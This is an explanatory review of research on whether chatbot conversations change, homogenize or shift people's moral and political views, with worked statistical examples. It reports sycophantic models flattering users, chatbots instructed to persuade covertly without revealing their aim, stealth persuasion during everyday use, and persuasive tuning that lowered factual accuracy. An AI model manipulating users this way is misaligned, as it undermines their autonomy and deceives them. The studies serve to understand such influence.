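# Does conversing with AI systems improve, homogenize or merely shift human moral views?

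## What are the three answers, and how is a change in moral views measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), computer systems that learn to produce language from vast amounts of text. People use chatbots to write emails and code, but also to think through moral questions, such as whether a mother may read her son's messages, whether a promise to a dead friend is still binding, or how to vote on assisted dying. Experimenters have shown that such conversations can change what a person thinks, but they have not settled what sort of change it is. Talking with AI systems might improve people's moral views. It might homogenize them, so that people who used to disagree come to think alike. Or it might merely shift them from one position to another, without making them better or less varied.

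The question matters because so many people use conversational AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, and *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the monthly users of all conversational AI systems at more than a billion. An influence too weak to notice in one person can matter at that scale, particularly if it pushes everyone the same way.

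### Who asks chatbots for moral guidance

There is no good count of how many of these people bring moral questions, only published figures on related topics. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that less than 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. A year later the company counted about 70 million requests about religion a week, nearly half of them about Islam, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). But a request about religion may only concern the date of a festival, and a message about work may contain a moral question.

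Cheng and colleagues sorted real messages by what the user wanted from the model. Some users wanted a verdict, as in "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?", while others wanted help reaching their own, for example by asking what different people might think of the boundary. In two public collections of conversations, users asked the model to settle the matter in more than 90% of messages about what to believe, which included moral judgements and questions such as what a friend meant by a text. Messages about what to do were split much more evenly between the two kinds of request.

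The same researchers collected 140,834 messages from 52 American users of ChatGPT and Claude, who donated their chat histories from December 2022 to August 2026. For a given person, the odds that a subjective personal message left the judgement, decision or wording to the model rose by about 40% a year. But such requests stayed flat as a share of all messages. The researchers had chosen people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for the public.

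Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025 and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). One might not expect this, since many religious institutions have spoken warily about AI. A general habit of seeking advice accounted for most of the link, as the same people also took moral questions to a wide range of other, non-religious advisers. They seem to consult chatbots in addition to clergy, not in place of them. The surveys cannot establish that religious practice causes people to ask chatbots more often. They also rely on people's reports of their own habits, which may be inaccurate, as the donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues underestimated how often they had asked a model to decide for them.

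When asked in the abstract, most people say they would prefer a human adviser. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer them too. They randomly assigned 642 participants to three groups. The group that saw only the dilemmas preferred an AI adviser in 27.4% of cases. The group that read both answers with the sources labeled chose the AI's in 46.8%, and the group that read them without labels chose it in 53.7%.

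As Meincke and colleagues point out, the rise from 27.4% may be partly an artefact of changing the question, rather than wholly an effect of good advice. The first group said whom they would rather consult, while the other two said which answer was more useful. The seven-point drop caused by the AI label is the sounder finding, since those two groups answered the same question about the same texts.

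Distrust also does little to protect people from influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. They moved most when the advice was deontological (based on duties and rules) rather than utilitarian (based on total benefit and harm). People expect AI to lean utilitarian and trust it less when it does, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. In an October 2026 poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, more than half of the adults who had sought personal or relationship advice from AI found it more helpful than friends or family, as reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. These adults had chosen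 to ask AI, so their satisfaction doesn't show how other people would feel. It also doesn't show that the advice changed their minds.

### What a moral view is

The term "moral views" covers moral judgements, value priorities and the moral part of political attitudes. Moral judgements are verdicts on a particular act or case, such as how wrong it is. Value priorities are the relative weight a person gives to general aims such as achievement, tradition or care for others. Political attitudes include attitudes to policies, which are only partly moral because they also rest on beliefs about what a policy would do.

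Suppose a woman learns that a colleague calls in sick when he is well, and she rates this 8 out of 10 for wrongness. While talking with a chatbot, she remembers that he has an ill child and no leave left, and her rating drops to 4. Her value priorities need not have changed. She cares about honesty and children as much as she did before, but had failed to see that her concern for children applied here. She also need not change her mind about whether the firm should demand doctors' notes, which depends partly on whether notes catch anyone. If she then learned how many hours doctors spend writing such notes, she might turn against the policy without thinking any better of her colleague.

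So an experimenter who changes people's support for a policy has not necessarily changed their values. A study that asks for a verdict on one case could also miss a slow change in what someone cares about.

### Improvement, homogenization and shift

An improvement is a change that makes moral views better by a stated standard, which may concern the content of the views or how people reached them. Philosophers disagree about which standard to use. Homogenization is a decrease in the differences between people's views, whether or not the average view changes. A shift is a change that does not reduce those differences and has not been shown to be an improvement. It usually appears as movement in the average view, and it is called drift when it builds up over time.

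Suppose five people rate how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 to 10, talk with a chatbot, and rate it again. The table shows four possible results.

| | Ann | Ben | Cai | Dee | Eli | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Case A | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Case B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Case C | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
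| Case D | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 1 |

The standard deviation measures spread. To get it, take each person's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Before the conversation the squares are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9. They average 4, a quantity that statisticians call the variance, and the root of 4 is 2. (Researchers often divide by one less than the number of people, which would give 2.2 here and makes almost no difference in a large sample.)

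In Case A everyone becomes two points harsher, so the mean moves but the spread stays the same. This is a simple shift. In Case B the mean stays at 5 and the spread halves, so the group has homogenized. In Case C all five people change their minds, by 2.8 points on average, which is more than in Case A. But the mean and spread stay the same, so comparing only those two figures before and after would miss the change.

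Case D combines two of these changes. Suppose the chatbot's answer amounts to a 7, and each person moves halfway towards it. The mean rises to 6 and the spread falls to 1, so the same process has shifted the views and made them more alike. If 7 is the better answer, the change is also an improvement.

The table doesn't show whether 7 is the better answer. In Case A, the five end up wiser if the act is a cruelty they had been excusing, but more judgmental if it is a harmless breach of custom. The ratings are the same either way. They also don't show whether Ann thought harder about the act or simply gave in.

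### How experimenters measure a change

In the usual experiment, researchers ask participants for their views on a subject, then randomly assign them either to discuss it with a chatbot or to join a control group. The control group has no conversation or a neutral one, about gardening for instance. The researchers then ask the same questions again and compare how much the two groups' views changed.

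The control group is needed because people's answers can change even without discussing the act. Suppose the mean rating rises from 5 to 7 among people who discussed the act, and from 5 to 5.5 among those who discussed gardening. The conversation about the act then accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation to get an effect size, *d*. With a standard deviation of 2, *d* is 0.75. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

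This figure is useful, but it measures only the difference in averages. If the control group had not moved, Case A would score a *d* of 1, while Cases B and C would score 0. A researcher has to compare the spread of the two groups to detect the narrowing in Case B, and follow individuals to detect the reshuffling in Case C, for example by checking whether people keep their rank order. Following individuals still requires a control group, because careless answering also produces reshuffling.

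The rating scale can also produce a false narrowing. If all five people move up by four points, Eli should land on 12, but the scale stops at 10. The ratings become 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10, and the standard deviation drops from 2 to 1.5, even though the five opinions are as far apart as before.

Participants' guesses about a study's purpose can also distort its results. Someone who has spent ten minutes reading arguments against eating meat can guess what the experimenter hopes to see and may answer accordingly. A control group that chatted about gardening gets no such hint, so subtracting its change does not remove this bias. Researchers can hide the study's purpose by adding unrelated questions, or give the comparison group a chatbot that argues the opposite case, so that both groups feel the same pressure to change their answers.

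Asking the same question twice can distort the results. Some participants remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, which hides real change. Others start thinking about the issue only because of the first question. Comparing the two groups corrects for this if it happens equally in both, but not if the first question causes people to be influenced more by the chatbot than they otherwise would be. To address that problem, researchers can skip the first measurement for some participants and see whether the result holds.

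Many experimenters take the second measurement within minutes. Meincke and colleagues, for instance, recorded immediate preferences and not what people went on to do. An effect measured so soon may fade by the following week. One conversation in a paid study may also be a poor guide to ordinary life, where people can have hundreds in private. OpenAI reported in 2026 that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. Cheng and colleagues warn that people behave quite differently with chatbots when they know a researcher is watching.

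### Where a chatbot's leanings come from

Case D assumed that the chatbot had an answer of its own, a 7. An LLM can get such a leaning from its training. It first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up the moral assumptions of whoever wrote most of that text. The company then trains it further, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit the company's written principles, so the model also picks up the raters' tastes and the company's policies. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that when Meincke and colleagues told Appiah that readers liked GPT-4's advice about as much as his, he attributed this to the model's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. That is a conjecture about one model, but an adviser of the kind he describes would pull people towards a common middle.

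A model can also show a leaning through what it leaves out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from four American universities asked a range of leading models 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. OSV News reported that the models tended to leave religion out of their answers. If most chatbots share a habit like that, the opinions a person gets from three of them are not independent.

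Training can also push people's views further apart. Raters like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns from their preferences can become sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them. In the five-person example, a chatbot that told Ann and Eli they were sensible might move each of them one point closer to the extremes, to 1 and 9. The mean would stay at 5, but the standard deviation would rise from 2 to 2.6.

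Whoever deploys a model can give it written instructions that the user never sees, such as to stay neutral, to ask questions, or to argue that an act is wrong. Experimenters use these instructions to create different conditions. The same model can therefore move people up the scale in one study, down it in another, and in no consistent direction in a third. A result obtained with one set of instructions may not hold for the same model in everyday use.

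## Can a chatbot that argues for a position change a person's moral judgements?

A chatbot can change a person's moral judgements, at least about the cases they have just discussed. Experimenters have used chatbots to change people's judgements about killing one person to save five, breaking a promise to an uncle, and nepotism at work. It is less clear whether people respond to the chatbot's reasons or only to its verdict, and whether the change extends to other cases.

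### Advice on trolley problems

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers chose three answers on each side and gave one to each of 1,851 Americans, along with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

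In both versions, participants who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than those who had read an argument against it. In the bridge version, most participants in each group agreed with the argument they had read. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed "moral advisor" made little difference.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without any advice. But the answers they imagined giving depended on which advice they had read, which would not have happened if they had been right. Only 67% thought that other people would have answered the same way without advice.

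The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They planned this restriction in advance, but it may exaggerate the influence. If some people who disagreed with the advice later misremembered it as matching their own view, the analysis would drop them and keep the people who had agreed. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it measures the difference in judgements between people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved people from their starting point.

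ChatGPT's arguments in 2022 were fluent but shallow. In a follow-up with 1,269 people, the same researchers tested whether the arguments mattered at all. They released the study as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Half of the transcripts gave reasons for or against the sacrifice, and half gave only a recommendation. People did not accept the advice more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they thought the adviser was human, so the result does not seem to be specific to advice from machines. The researchers suggest that advice offers an escape from a dilemma, since someone who finds both options terrible may be glad to let another party choose.

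### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

A person who changes their mind because an adviser said so is deferring, whereas one who does so because they find the adviser's reasons good is using their own judgement. Many philosophers think this difference matters more in ethics than in physics. It is sensible to believe in an exotic state of matter because a physicist says it exists, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so.

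In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to find out which of the two happens with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then learns that a buyer online would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

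In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read short passages of advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice was no more persuasive when it was attributed to him.

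In Study 2, 490 people answered a dilemma and then put their own questions to "AdviceAI", a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version far lower. AdviceAI then presented a pre-written passage of selfish or altruistic advice about the original dilemma, and the effect of this advice did not differ significantly between the two versions. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice had an effect of about 18 points from either version, and altruistic advice had an effect of about 6 points from the helpful version and 11 from the useless one.

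In Study 3, AdviceAI gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. The version without reasons recommended the higher price and then restated the dilemma. The absurd version warned that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice without reasons moved answers 7 points towards the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people roughly check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it unless something is obviously wrong.

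That conclusion may be too strong. The reported averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 3 points. Readers could also see the appeal of an extra $100 for themselves, because even the version without reasons mentioned both prices. Those who followed the bare recommendation may have been thinking about the money rather than deferring. Trolley problems have the same weakness, since readers can already see that five lives are at stake against one. A better test would use recommendations whose grounds readers could not guess.

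Other experiments suggest that advice influences some judgements more than others. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but that some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, while trust in AI made no difference. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation, found that people often reversed their first decision after reading advice against it, and did so more when they considered the advice helpful. This fits the idea that people judge the advice itself, if only roughly, and pay little attention to who gives it.

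### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The advice in those experiments was fixed text. In a real conversation, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons, which might make it more persuasive. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

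After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot that ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. They spoke aloud and it replied in text. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

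The persuasive chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to repair the harm. If the rating was below 5, it brought up aggravating ones, such as foreseeable damage or a neglected duty. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed to sound neutral, to persuade through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

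The table gives the average ratings of the people who completed the follow-up. Only 26 of them had rated any of the persuasion acts below 5.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued that the act was worse (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued that the act was less bad (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

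Participants' judgements moved toward the chatbot's position whether it argued for harsher or more lenient ones, and the neutral chats produced no significant change. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes from 0.735 to 1.576 just after the conversation and from 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later (their main text gives the highest figure as 2.269). These figures, mostly large by the usual convention and very large at two weeks, evidently come from dividing the change by something smaller than the ordinary standard deviation of the ratings. Dividing by that standard deviation, averaged over the two measurements, gives effects that are still substantial for a five-minute conversation: about 0.95 at both times in the harsher direction, and 0.58 and then 0.69 in the more lenient one.

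The claim that the effect grew over time is weak. In their own tests, the researchers found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and those two weeks later, in either direction.

How the chatbot chose which direction to argue is also a problem. Chance factors such as a passing mood affect every rating, so unusually high ratings tend to fall when people answer again and unusually low ones tend to rise. This effect, called regression to the mean, would move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued. The neutral row in the table cannot rule it out, because that row combines high and low ratings, whose movements cancel.

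Teng and colleagues therefore split the ratings in the neutral condition into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. However, the gap between the two conditions also narrowed, so the part of the change due to the chatbot shrank.

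The neutral chats differed from the persuasive ones in topic as well as aim. Five minutes of balanced discussion about the manager and the relative might also have lowered a rating of 8 or raised a rating of 3 by bringing up the other side. To separate the effect of persuasion from that of discussion, the researchers would have needed a third chatbot that discussed the act without arguing for either side.

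Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer deserved to be punished. Just after the conversation, these ratings had shifted slightly towards the chatbot's position (*d* = 0.305), but two weeks later this overall effect had disappeared. When the researchers analysed each direction separately, they found a significant change only at the follow-up, and only where the chatbot had argued that the act was worse. The chatbot had no instructions to talk about punishment, so the simplest reading is that changing people's judgement of an act only weakly affects how severely they think it should be punished.

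Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, since participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence at best, because people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade them.

A chatbot that argues against everyone's first answer pushes both strict and lenient people towards the middle. If millions of people used one, their judgements might well become more alike. That effect would come from the chatbot opposing first answers, so it wouldn't necessarily occur with a chatbot that argued for whatever the user already thought.

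### Separating concern for rules from concern for outcomes

Neither ratings of wrongness nor answers to a trolley problem show which of a person's moral concerns has changed. Someone may refuse to push a stranger in front of the trolley to save others because they think killing is always wrong, or because they care little about the total number of deaths. Process dissociation, a method psychologists first developed to study memory, is meant to separate these two tendencies. Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted it to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

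The method compares people's answers to two versions of the same dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who is about to hit a mother carrying a child. In the incongruent version, the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. Concern for outcomes favors swerving, while a rule against harming people forbids it. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place, so both considerations count against swerving.

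The model behind the method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harmful act on principle with probability D, and otherwise they accept it. In a congruent dilemma, judging by outcomes and judging on principle both lead to rejection, so

P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma, judging by outcomes leads the person to accept the harm. Only principle can lead to rejection, so

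P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the incongruent equation from the congruent one leaves U, and dividing the incongruent one by 1 − U leaves D:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Ann rejects the harmful act in nine of ten congruent dilemmas and six of ten incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Ben rejects it in seven of ten congruent dilemmas and six of ten incongruent ones, so his U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.67. Most trolley problems are incongruent, and a researcher who used only incongruent dilemmas would give Ann and Ben the same score. Both of their D scores are above the average of 0.47 reported in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025), where U averaged 0.19.

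The scores are better for comparing groups than for describing individuals, because with only ten dilemmas of each kind, changing one answer on a congruent dilemma moves a person's U by 0.1. D is also undefined for someone who always judges by outcomes, because 1 − U is then zero. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a high D may reflect a gut aversion to causing harm as well as a belief in moral rules.

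### One chatbot for duties and one for consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used this method to test whether a chatbot can change one of these tendencies without changing the other. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, a deontological one that argued from duties and rules and a utilitarian one that argued from overall benefit. In Study 1, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed all 20 with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged each dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, on their own.

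The scores in the table are standardized, so 0 is the average over the whole study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

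Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, which are still medium-sized effects.

Users of the deontological chatbot had kept about 72% of their gain by then, and users of the utilitarian one about 81%. Only the deontological decline was statistically significant, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian influence may last longer. The evidence for this is thin, because the declines were 0.23 and 0.16, and a significant decline in one group but not the other doesn't show that the two declines differ.

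Study 1 had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been. The comparison between the two chatbots is still fair, because any effect of answering the dilemmas again should have appeared in both groups. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds, and they may have been the ones who found the conversations least convincing.

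Study 2, with 274 American participants, added a group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, users of the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77), and users of the utilitarian chatbot had a stronger utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67). This time the deontological chatbot also weakened utilitarian inclination (*d* = −0.75), so the influence was less selective than it had appeared in Study 1.

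Neither chatbot clearly made its users more alike. In Study 1, the standard deviation of deontological inclination among users of the deontological chatbot went from 0.87 to 0.84 and then to 0.94. Among users of the utilitarian chatbot, the standard deviation of utilitarian inclination rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and then to 1.05. Unlike in Case D of the earlier example, the average shifted without homogenization. The two groups moved in different directions and ended up further apart than they started, so the movement alone cannot count as improvement.

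Lyu and colleagues then asked whether the change carried over to politics. Participants in Study 2 rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. None of the conversations had been about these policies. The researchers estimated each chatbot's indirect effect on support for the policies, through the moral inclination it had strengthened. The deontological chatbot indirectly reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies, and their agreement with 10 of them, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy.

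The list includes both left-wing and right-wing causes, so the deontological chatbot did not simply make people more conservative or more liberal. Lyu and colleagues think it made people warier of any new policy that might violate a moral value, and so more inclined to leave things as they are. A simpler explanation is that people kept saying no because they had just heard arguments for doing so in 20 dilemmas.

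These policy effects are also less certain than the effects on the dilemmas. To calculate them, the researchers multiplied the chatbot's effect on people's deontological inclination by the strength of the link between that inclination and their policy views. Random assignment supports only the first part of this calculation. Religious people, for example, might both reject harm in the dilemmas and oppose abortion, without one causing the other. The result is also an indirect effect, not the total difference in support between people who used the chatbot and people who didn't, which is what would matter in a referendum.

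### What a lasting change shows

Lyu and colleagues take the two-week results as evidence of internalization, meaning that participants had made the chatbot's principles their own and were not just going along with it. The results do count against mere politeness or a passing mood as the explanation, because participants answered alone, long after the conversation.

The follow-up results in both Lyu's and Teng's experiments could reflect memory, because participants judged the same cases they had discussed. Someone who remembers deciding that the driver should not swerve can repeat that verdict without having become more deontological. Two weeks would weaken such memories but probably not erase them, particularly in Teng's study, where participants had only eight short scenarios to remember and had talked for five minutes about four of them.

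A person may also remember a reason. If the woman in the earlier example still thinks of her colleague's ill child two weeks later, her milder judgement has lasted for a good reason, though her values haven't changed. Teng and colleagues describe their results as changes in "moral values", but they measured verdicts on eight acts. To show that a value has changed, researchers would have to find the effect in cases the chatbot never mentioned. Lyu's policy questions come closest to this, but participants answered them in the same session as the conversations, so the answers can't show that a broader change lasts.

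Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects in their experiments would be short-lived, because people seemed to respond to the recommendation rather than the reasons for it. That need not conflict with the two-week results. Lyu's participants exchanged about 50 messages each with a chatbot that answered their objections, which gives people more chance to absorb the reasons, and to remember what they decided, than a four-sentence passage does.

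Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may have a more lasting influence than other people do, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But learning what others think differs from spending five minutes in an argument about it. Neither Teng's experiment nor Lyu's included a human persuader, so we can't tell from them whether a person arguing the same case for as long would have had a weaker effect.

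## What do the large studies of political persuasion show about values?

The large studies show that chatbots can change people's opinions about policies and candidates, mostly by giving them information, but they do not show that people's values change.

These experiments are much larger than those on moral dilemmas, and some include human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive on social and political issues than any of these groups. All the conversations took place in writing, which suits a system that can produce facts instantly.

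### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, then talked with one of 19 LLMs for nine minutes on average. The LLM was instructed to argue for one side of a political issue, and the experiments covered 707 issues in total. Participants then rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

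A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved them by about 6. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied why some chatbots were more persuasive than others. One reason was post-training, the further training of a model. The researchers tried two kinds of their own. In one, a model learned to imitate the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the other, a second model compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. The researchers also varied the chatbots' instructions and gave some chatbots details about the user, such as age, party and reasons for the initial opinion.

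The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect and what happened to the percentage of the chatbot's claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | +2.29 | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
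| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.59 | Rose in models with the same post-training |
| Tailoring to the individual | +0.43 | Not reported |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Tailoring mattered much less than many people had feared, and no method added more than one point. Information mattered a great deal. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, so part of the effect may come from something that often accompanies them, such as a confident tone.

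Two instructions that drew more directly on people's values made the model less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of moral concerns the listener already has. The other was deep canvassing, a nonjudgmental style of conversation in which people share personal stories and reflect on their own experience. This shows only that these models did not use appeals to values well in a short written chat, not that such appeals fail in general.

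### Voters, and people who were not expecting an argument

Lin and colleagues studied elections in a paper that Nature published the same month. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

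*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

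When the researchers prevented the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This is stronger evidence for the role of information than the correlation found by Hackenburg and colleagues, because the researchers directly controlled whether the chatbot could use facts. Still, a chatbot that isn't allowed to cite facts may also sound evasive, which could explain part of the drop.

In both studies, the chatbots moved people who disagreed with them more than people who already agreed. A chatbot that argued the same side to everyone would therefore tend to narrow the range of opinion as well as shift it, as in Case D of the five-person example. Some of that narrowing might occur only because people who already agreed were near the upper limit of the scale and had little room to move. The researchers randomized which side each chatbot took, so the experiments were not designed to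 shift opinion overall.

People may be harder to influence in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an assistant that subtly promoted a position on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) while people used it for everyday purposes. Researchers chose this topic because it could come up naturally in many conversations. Over eight weeks, the assistant had little effect on people's political views. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

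People who want help with an email may pay little attention to a passing remark about basic income. Participants in the open conversation may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Either way, the large effects come from people who were deliberately discussing an issue, so these effects are a poor guide to how much everyday use shifts people's views.

### Changing facts and changing values

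In the earlier example, the woman could turn against doctors' notes without any change in her values. A simple formula can separate the beliefs in such an attitude from the values. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether her city should make its buses free. She cares about helping people get around, but also about home care for the elderly, which the city would have to cut to pay for the buses. As a simplification, her support might be

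support = (weight on travel × expected gain in travel) − (weight on care × expected loss of care)

If her weights are 2 for travel and 3 for care, and she expects a gain of 4 and a loss of 2, her support is 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, and she favors the policy. A chatbot then tells her that the buses would cost twice as much as she thought, so she now expects a loss of 4. Her support falls to 2 × 4 − 3 × 4 = −4, and she turns against the policy even though her values have not changed.

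The chatbot could instead have persuaded her that home care matters twice as much as she had thought, raising that weight from 3 to 6. Her support would again be 2 × 4 − 6 × 2 = −4. Researchers who asked her only about free buses could not tell which change had happened.

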